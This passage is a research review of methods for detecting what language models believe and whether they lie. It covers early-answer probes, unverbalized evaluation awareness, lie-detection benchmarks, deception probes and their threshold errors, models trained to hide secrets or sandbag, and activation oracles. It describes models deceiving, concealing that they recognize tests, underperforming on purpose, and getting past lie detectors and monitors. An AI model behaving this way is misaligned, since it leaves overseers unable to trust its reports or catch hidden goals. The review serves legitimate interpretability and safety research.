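- In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the forced answer of Qwen3-4B changed during the reasoning on only 32% of queries. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.
- In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models stopped after their first step gave the right answer in under 5% of the cases they eventually got right.
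- In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted the final answer before any reasoning with an AUC above 0.9 on most easy tasks, but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction.

Logical deduction was also the task on which reasoning improved accuracy the most. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because a model tends to have its answer early when it doesn't need the reasoning to find it. The 32% figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Datta and colleagues included questions about which software tool to use, where the answer almost never changed, and multiple-choice questions, where it changed about half the time.

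### A belief, a guess or a disposition?

Under the working definition, a model believes a claim only if it treats the claim as true across tasks, and none of these experiments tests that. They predict a letter, a number or an action in the same conversation. When R1's answer of "B" to a recall question can be predicted early, R1 may well be relying on a fact that it would use elsewhere, but the prediction alone doesn't show this.

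On harder problems, the early answer is often a guess. Scalena and colleagues found many answers that gpt-oss-20b gave with fairly high confidence (69% on average) but later dropped. They also point out that forced answering pushes a model to settle on an answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per reasoning text, so a single forced answer is a noisy measurement.

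Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to distinguish temporary answers from final ones, which you can't do by looking at one forced answer. In most settings, the probes detected the boundary within two sentences more than 90% of the time, but the figure was 62% for Gemma on the math problems used to train the probes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, explain why an answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines the final answer before the model has written a word, even if the answer depends on a long calculation. They therefore count a model as committed once the margin between "yes" and "no" reaches 2 in favor of its eventual answer (a probability of 88%), provided the preferred answer doesn't change again before it appears in the text.

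On simple arithmetic questions, such as whether four numbers add up to an even number, Qwen3-4B committed to an answer an average of 17–31 tokens before giving it. Some of these early answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues call what they measure closer to a forecast or preference than to a belief. Shifting the activations changed the margin slightly but rarely changed the answer the model wrote.

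A probe with a high score might also be detecting the next word rather than the model's decision about its final answer. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and read its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time, while another identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

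On MMLU, however, Han and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's final answer was easier to read from its activations than the next option it would mention. A probe could often predict the final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option. This makes it less likely that Boppana and colleagues' early readings only reflect upcoming words. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal.

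The best evidence for a disposition comes from models deciding whether to use a software tool, such as a function that sets the volume. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted this decision with linear probes, which had AUCs above 0.9 before the first token of reasoning. The researchers then steered the models along the difference between the average activations for using a tool and not using one. The strongest steering changed the decision in 11–79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering.

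In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark". It originally replied that it had no tool for playing music. When steered, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100 instead. Steering along an unrelated direction never changed the decision, so the effect wasn't due only to disturbing the activations. But the researchers steered the model throughout its reasoning and answer, so the experiment shows that this direction influences the decision, not that the state before the reasoning determines it.

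*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction for the answer token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. However, removing a direction that helps the model write a particular token could disrupt the answer even if the model hadn't decided on one.

### A suspicion missing from the reasoning

A model's reasoning can leave out other beliefs besides its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6, made by their employer Anthropic, suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it needs no labels for what the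 model suspects.

The researchers then described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description showed awareness of a test. The share of responses counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally lowered the rate, as you would expect if the rate tracked suspicion.

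The rate still doesn't measure how strongly the model believes anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the model's true belief is unobservable, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognize the format and still think an ordinary user had sent the problem. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own text did.

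Asking the model directly also reveals more than its reasoning does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when the institute asked it after an interaction, but it had raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time. The question may have created some of that suspicion, because it lets the model look back over the conversation and notice clues it had missed. An activation recorded during the original response avoids this problem.

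Checking such readings requires knowing what the model recognized in each case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with AUCs above 0.7 in six models. But a model could process the two kinds of prompt differently without recognizing either as a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. None of the ten linear probes and two other methods of reading activations reliably predicted the symbol.

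They had built these methods on the original model, so the methods may have been at a disadvantage on the retrained one. The symbol is also an imperfect label. When a prompt reminded the model of the rule, the symbol appeared in replies to nearly every MMLU question but in only 5% of replies to a set of harmful requests, so its use seems to depend heavily on whether the prompt looks like an exam.

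## Can probes or questions show that a model is lying?

In most of this research, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is lying if it believes the capital is Canberra, and otherwise it is just wrong, so checking the answer isn't enough to show that the model lied.

This makes lie detectors hard to test. To measure how often a detector is right, you need examples of lies, and to know that an example is a lie, you have to know what the model believed when it answered. But a reliable way to find that out would already be a lie detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call this a form of circularity. In practice, researchers can only use lies they can catch some other way, so their tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to catch.

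### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

One approach is to train a model so that there is little doubt about what it knows. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contains "Bob". The incorrect answers follow a rule for each kind of question. In arithmetic, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78 as true.

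The researchers made 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the right answer and the model's answer nearly always match, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The two answers differ with Bob, so the test shows which one the probe has learned.

The probes mostly kept detecting the right answer in the middle layers but sometimes switched to Bob's answer in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe. You can choose this layer without knowing anything about Bob.

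They measured success as a share of the gap between two other probes:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, scored against the truth. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best probe's AUC was 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

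CCS, the method that needs no labels, recovered 54% in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. The drop matters because the main advantage of CCS is supposed to be that it can learn from questions nobody can label.

These results show that information about the right answer can remain in the activations while the output follows a different rule. A lie detector depends on this. But it isn't clear that the models are lying. Several prompts include questions like "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?", and if Bob is a character who thinks the biggest city is the capital, "Yes" is an accurate answer about Bob.

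### Asking without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* tests ordinary models for lying and uses only questions to establish what they believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to say something false. Separately, they ask the model neutrally about the same fact, for example what the US poverty rate was in 2020.

They ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief and don't count anything it says under pressure as a lie. Otherwise, a second language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the one made without it. They count a mismatch as a lie. If a model gives the same wrong poverty rate both times, they count it as inaccurate but honest.

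Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of scenarios. Models trained with more compute were more accurate but tended to lie more often. Hand labels matched the automatic result in 86% of 150 examples.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its answer had been true, with a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 84% of cases. That is encouraging, but the labels also came from asking the model questions.

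MASK assumes that a model believes the same thing under pressure as it does without it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, partly because the model may be playing a role, as in the Darwin experiments. A model that says false things in a role isn't lying, just as an actor on stage isn't. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are safe, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions ("I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight").

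A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If Gemini believes it is Qwen in that conversation, then "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious fiction and prompts that offer new evidence, so this objection applies to some of their scenarios more than others.

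### A deception probe and its threshold

Several later studies use the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) as a baseline. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe on models instructed to be honest or to deceive, then tested it on models that deceive without being instructed to. In one test, a model playing a trading bot acts on an insider tip and then has to report to its boss.

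Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe by having a model process factual statements, some after a system prompt calling for honesty and others after one calling for deception. They cut the last five words from each statement, which usually removes the part that makes it true or false, and fitted a linear classifier to the activations at the last five remaining tokens. They scored a reply by averaging the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

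The probe also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose theirs to flag only 1% of harmless replies, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of the tokens across all harmless replies scored above it, instead of 1% of the replies. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

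Pooling can set a threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all with a score of 0, and two have five tokens each, all with a score of 3. Only 10 of the 19,610 tokens score above 0, so a threshold of 0.1 easily satisfies the rule for tokens, but it flags two of the 100 replies. To flag no more than one, the threshold has to rise to 3, and the probe will then miss a lie with an average score of 2.

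The correction doesn't change the probe's AUC, but a probe with a high AUC can still miss most lies when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of these claims at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and only 19% at 1%.

That probe also can't have read the beliefs of the model that made the claims, which was Gemini. Gemini's activations aren't public, so the researchers replayed its conversations through a different model and probed that one. The second model's activations evidently reflected that something in the text was wrong, as a human reader might notice.

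The instructions used for the training data also strongly affect how well a probe performs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and finds that the system prompt accounts for 71% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens.

### Liars' Bench

Later in 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies for testing detectors. It includes lies that models told because of a prompt and lies that researchers trained them to tell. According to Cooney and colleagues, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a detector based on follow-up questions both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the collection's settings.

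*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how replies are labeled in the simplest setting. The user asks whether a statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gives the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. In another setting, the convincing game, the model has to claim the opposite of an established description of itself.

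A third setting relies on models' reluctance to help with dangerous requests. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses or other hazards and says that a correct answer will lead to a weapon. If the model then answers incorrectly, it may be lying to prevent harm. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this on Gemma 3 27B, the model often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so deliberately to obstruct the user. Because it admitted this in the same message, it was probably not trying to deceive the user.

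Some of the labels also look unreliable. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety restrictions check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B replies in this setting. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the replies labeled honest and 34% of those labeled as lies. The checking model can make mistakes too, but if the key is wrong, a reply labeled as a lie may be correct.

### Do trained liars believe otherwise?

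Teaching a model a secret and then training it to deny the secret may not produce denials you can safely label as lies. Smith and colleagues were at first optimistic about this method, but they now argue that ordinary fine-tuning trains what a model does and doesn't guarantee that it holds any particular belief. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the words as a reflex with no belief involved.

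They compare this to deception in animals. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever anyone thinks of it. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime before, not because it wants its owner to believe it needs to go out. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. To tell the dog from the poker player, you have to vary what the audience believes and see whether the behavior changes, which few tests of lie detectors do.

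A lie as defined above doesn't require a plan like the poker player's. Smith and colleagues consider detecting known falsehoods instead of strategic deception. They conclude that doing so helps, but that you still have to establish what the model believes when it says something else.

Cooney and colleagues checked seven families of publicly available models trained to keep secrets and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. In some cases, nobody had looked for such evidence. The creators of one set of models, trained to underperform on tests, said the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". So if a detector fails on these models, it may be because the detector is bad or because the models aren't lying.

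### Thirteen liars with checked beliefs

To get better test cases, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms, meaning models given a known hidden behavior. They used two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before answering. The 13 models cover seven kinds of secret. One model does badly on math questions in English, but not in other languages. Another makes up citations when the topic is AI safety, and a third believes the user is a woman.

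The researchers wrote a system prompt describing the secret and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt in place. Another model lightly edited the answers. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the questions and edited answers, so that it would behave as if it had the prompt.

The resulting models discuss their secrets in their reasoning but deny them in their replies. If you ask one of the gender models to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "contente", the feminine form. If you ask whether it knows your gender, it reasons that it does but replies that it doesn't.

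To verify the models' beliefs, Cooney and colleagues removed any response whose reasoning contained no clear sign of the secret. But a model could learn to write such reasoning without believing it, so they also gave some of the models new tasks where the secret matters but doesn't come up directly. The two generations of gender models acted on the assigned gender in 60% and 78% of cases, though some of the other answers may have been acceptable without taking gender into account. The math models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including ones disguised as interview puzzles. This is better evidence of belief than earlier studies had, but it still comes from behavior and written reasoning.

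For comparison, the researchers built a test of prompted lying called Varied Deception. They chose trivia questions that each model could answer under a neutral prompt, then asked them using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

They tested four detectors:

- The **Apollo probe** is their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe.
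- The **Did-You-Lie probe** reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it just lied. Its training examples include models that lie and confess as well as models that lie and deny it, so it can't rely on the answer alone.
- The **unrelated-questions detector** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and feeds the differences between the "yes" and "no" log probabilities to a classifier. It needs no activations.
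- The **judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply, but not the system prompt, and rates how likely it is that the model lied.

They tested the four detectors on prompted lying in 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge was usually the most accurate, but it depends on access to the model's reasoning. The study's best case for a probe came from Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't reason before answering. On these models, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52–0.60, while the Apollo probe's was 0.74–0.84.

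The trained liars were much harder. These are the medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had verified the models' beliefs by looking for signs of them in the written reasoning, which favors a detector that reads that reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that researchers who use labels based on written reasoning can't tell whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model has spelled out.

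To find out why the probes did worse, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt instead of through fine-tuning. The Apollo probe was at chance here too, so it doesn't seem to work on this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its lower score on the fine-tuned model seems to come from the fine-tuning, which may have changed how the model represents its own lies.

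### Bad ranking or a bad threshold?

The AUCs in the table fall less than the balanced accuracies. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUC of 0.75 is well above chance. As with the model that said yes to everything, the scores contain information that the threshold discards.

If the scores for lies and for honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, roughly half of the Apollo probe's fall in balanced accuracy, from 0.85 to 0.52, reflects worse ranking, and the rest reflects a badly placed threshold. Under that assumption, an AUC of 0.91 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 with the best threshold, and an AUC of 0.75 allows about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUC as the Apollo probe on the trained models, and its balanced accuracy of 0.65 is close to the best possible. Most of its lead would then come from a better threshold rather than better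 information. This estimate is rough, because the real scores may not follow such curves and the medians combine different models.

The thresholds came from ordinary chatbot replies, as in the original work, and someone auditing a new model has no known lies to use to adjust them.

### Asking whether it lied

The simplest way to detect a lie is to ask the model "Did you lie?" But a lying model can lie again, and a model with nothing to hide may confess anyway. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B whether it had various hidden behaviors that nobody had trained into it. It said yes 18–20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Many of the earlier models trained to lie were built on Llama 3.3 70B, so their confessions aren't good evidence that they are hiding something.

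In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies of 12 kinds, partly from MASK, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say more accurately whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new kinds, hardly better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98–0.99 without this training.

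In one of their settings, a model sees examples in which a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred wrong answer to a new question and gives a plausible argument that never mentions the star. Hopkins and colleagues labeled this a lie, but they acknowledge that the model may not have access to the reason for its choice. In that case, it sincerely gives a wrong explanation, and training could not teach it to report a lie it didn't know about. Their labels were unreliable in general, and about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the replies with more information.

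They also found that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. One possible reason is that the third-person question lets a model stop playing a role. But it also turns the task into checking a transcript for contradictions, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model knew it was lying at the time.

### Better probes on the same models

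Four months after Cooney and colleagues' paper, a larger probe did much better on some of the same models that had been trained to lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the text. Their best designs combine activations from six layers and many tokens. After a model denies having a hidden goal, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and compare the probe's scores.

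Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. The AUC was above 0.90 on five of the eight, about 0.8 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the model that underperforms in math. These numbers aren't fully comparable with the earlier median of 0.75, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had classified as lies, and honest denials that the monitor had not classified as lies.

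The probes had almost no advantage over asking. For each model, the researchers also compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying that it had been untruthful. The margin between these probabilities had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the best probe. So a model can deny its goal in words while its output probabilities reveal it, and anyone with access to those probabilities can detect this without a probe.

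The low score on the math model raises the circularity again. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe is right and the label is wrong, because the model may not believe it has the goal when asked about it. They support this with a second method of reading activations and with the finding that the AUC rises to 0.93 once the conversation includes an example of the hidden behavior. They may well be right, but they kept only denials where the model's written reasoning had indicated a lie. If such reasoning can appear without the belief, the labels for the other seven models are less certain too. And if a low score can always mean that the belief is missing, no model organism could show that the probe is wrong.

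### How reliable would a detector have to be?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if they only pick up something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors will justify confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has a goal of copying itself to another computer.

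An example shows how different these standards are. If 1,000 of a million replies are lies, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies will flag 732 lies and 9,990 honest replies, so only about 7% of the flagged replies are lies. This is good enough for the weak hope, because an auditor can review about 11,000 replies instead of a million and still find most of the lies.

For the strong hope, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a goal. You ask, it denies it, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. The chance that it is lying is now

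(0.5 × 0.268) / (0.5 × 0.268 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 21%

That is far from 5%. Asking ten more questions won't help much if the probe misses the same kind of lie every time. The calculation also assumes that the probe's error rates on the test will hold for the new model, and the results on models trained to lie give little reason to expect that.

Evidence of a model's beliefs would help predict whether it will repeat a harmful action. A single harmful action could be an accident, but a repeat is more likely if the model also believed it had a harmful goal. However, a model can be dangerous without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two equally hostile models, one that is deceptive and one that treats its hostility as justified. A probe flagged the deceptive model every time but never flagged the other.

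## What happens when asking and probing are combined?

Some lie detectors combine the two methods by asking a model whether it lied and then probing the activations at its answer. Researchers have also trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, and have altered a model's activations and then asked the model whether it detected the change. Combining the methods might save work or labeled data, but it reveals more about a model only if it provides information that neither an ordinary prompt nor an ordinary probe would.

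### Ask a question, then probe

A plain probe reads whatever the model computed while processing the text. If nothing prompted the model to classify a message as violent or not, for example, the evidence may be spread over many tokens. A question at the end prompts the model to gather that evidence at the last token, just before its answer.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this combination at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They added a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", after each passage and fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the last token. They compared this prompted probe with a plain probe, which used the passage without the question, and with asking the model, which they scored by the margin between "Yes" and "No".

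There were four tasks. Two were to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labeled by experts. The third was to find the wrong answers among 10,000 that GPT-4o had given to hard factual questions, and the fourth was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones.

Asking needed no labels and was a strong baseline. The prompted probe had a higher AUC than the plain probe, especially when labeled examples were scarce. With enough examples, even the plain probe could beat asking. Putting up to 32 labeled examples in the prompt instead of training a probe on them didn't help, and on the harassment and violence tasks it tended to make the answers worse.

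All the probes detected wrong factual answers much better than asking did, but the way the researchers built that dataset may have helped. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. Every answer to a given question therefore had the same label, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard for the model, without judging the answers.

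Does the added question bring out new information? Three of the results suggest that it mostly makes existing information easier to read:

- A classifier given both the prompted probe's score and the model's margin did about as well as the better of the two alone. (Averaging a probe's and a query's predictions had sometimes helped in the earlier experiments on small models.)
- With plenty of labels, a probe that never saw the question did about as well as the prompted probe. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary, and took each feature's maximum over the whole passage.
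- An unsupervised method that looks for the main direction of variation in the prompted activations never beat asking. Without labels, then, reading those activations gained nothing over reading the answer.

Tillman and Mossing report that combining asking and probing works better than either method alone, which is a real advantage for someone with a hundred labeled examples. The prompted probe also generalized at least as well as the plain probe when they trained on English text and tested on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on single messages.

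A prompted probe takes extra computation because the model has to run again. Suppose you want to check a 1,000-token conversation for ten kinds of content, with a 20-token question for each. If the question comes both before and after the conversation, the model has to process the whole conversation ten times, which takes more than 10,000 tokens. If the question comes only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and then each question separately, for a total of 1,200 tokens. Putting the question only at the end worked almost as well as putting it in both places.

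The comparison is probably unfair to asking, because Tillman and Mossing put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly outperformed their best methods. They point out that if a model had learned to cover for its own bad outputs, a monitoring question could alert it that it was being monitored. Plain probes avoid this risk because they add nothing to the text.

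### Ask a second model about the first one's activations

Every probe described so far answers one fixed question. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks and called them activation oracles.

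An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation. After an early layer, the researchers add a target activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A target activation of (0, 10) shrinks to (0, 5) to match that length, and adding it to h gives (3, 9). The oracle then processes the result like any other text.

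The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" In most, the task was to give the words just before or after the place the activations came from, which takes no human labeling.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep three kinds of secret. One group of 20 models gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Another model follows hidden instructions written in code, and on that model the oracle scored only slightly higher than the earlier method, 59% to 52%. Having the model complete a text such as "The secret is...", which uses no activations, worked better than the oracle on the coded instructions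 but not on the other two kinds of secret.

On a fourth task, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. It helped an auditor identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a specialized method did.

The secret words never appeared in the prompts, and the oracles had never seen activations from the fine-tuned models, so the activations must have supplied some information. But an oracle is a capable language model, and in general its right answers can come from what the target computed, the text the target was reading, or what the oracle already knows.

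### Where do the answers come from?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these sources. They define privileged information as information that you can get from a model's internals but not by prompting it. They started with a test from earlier work, in which the describing model has to name, for example, the currency of a country that the target has just read about. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text instead of the activations.

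| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, with no training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations gave no advantage over reading the text. The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the Llama activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. This method also averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of question. A describing model could therefore pass the test by recovering the input text and answering from general knowledge, a shortcut known as text inversion.

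To rule this out, the questions have to be about facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, with details such as a favorite food and a country of origin. In the first version, the details fit the person's name, and the trained describing model got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, accuracy on the country fell to 3%. With invented names and invented details, accuracy was zero for every attribute.

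On the shuffled version, the answers fit the original, stereotypical details better than the ones the target had learned. The describing model apparently inferred its answers from the name.

In the most telling control, the researchers taught facts about invented people to the describing model instead of the target, then gave the describing model the target's activations. Averaged over the six attributes, the describing model was right 27% of the time, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were lucky guesses, but the target's knowledge made no visible difference.

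A linear probe on the informed target's activations averaged only about 25%, though. Perhaps the facts aren't easy to read from the activations that a name produces, in which case the describing model isn't the only cause of the poor results.

Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point in their reply to an earlier version of this work. They rebuilt the shuffled test and found that accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all their training data. Their targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the targets' knowledge was fragile. An oracle built on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although adding more kinds of training data made no clear difference to its score.

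### Harder tests and a familiar threshold problem

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) applied the published oracles to ordinary models. When asked which number a model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept replying "10" or "12", even when the answer was 138 or −8,369.

Another test used logic and math puzzles, each in a complete version and a version with information missing. The researchers forced the model to write the same words after both versions, so the nearby text was identical even though the puzzles differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. When the researchers asked about topics censored in China, the oracle's answers were as good or better without any activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later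 version of the study, recommends that every future test include a check without activations.

Researchers disagree about how well oracles detect sycophancy. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the user's stated preference had swayed a model's answer, and got an AUC of 0.60 at best. A probe reached 0.77, although they scored it on its own training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but the margin between its "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. The margin therefore does help identify sycophancy, but the threshold between the oracle's "Yes" and "No" is offset.

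This can't fully explain the earlier result if that AUC already came from the margins. If it came from the oracle's yes-or-no answers, it would equal balanced accuracy, and the reply would apply.

Bauer and colleagues also show that the original oracle does better with more activations. When asked why a model was about to change its mind, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. The second score beat that of an ordinary model that could read the whole text, which is some evidence that the activations contain information beyond the input.

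Oracles also give wrong answers as confidently as right ones, but asking repeatedly helps tell them apart. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy from 47% to 94% by accepting an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, though this produced an answer in only about a fifth of cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) likewise found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that agreement among twenty attempts gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers. If you can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one is better.

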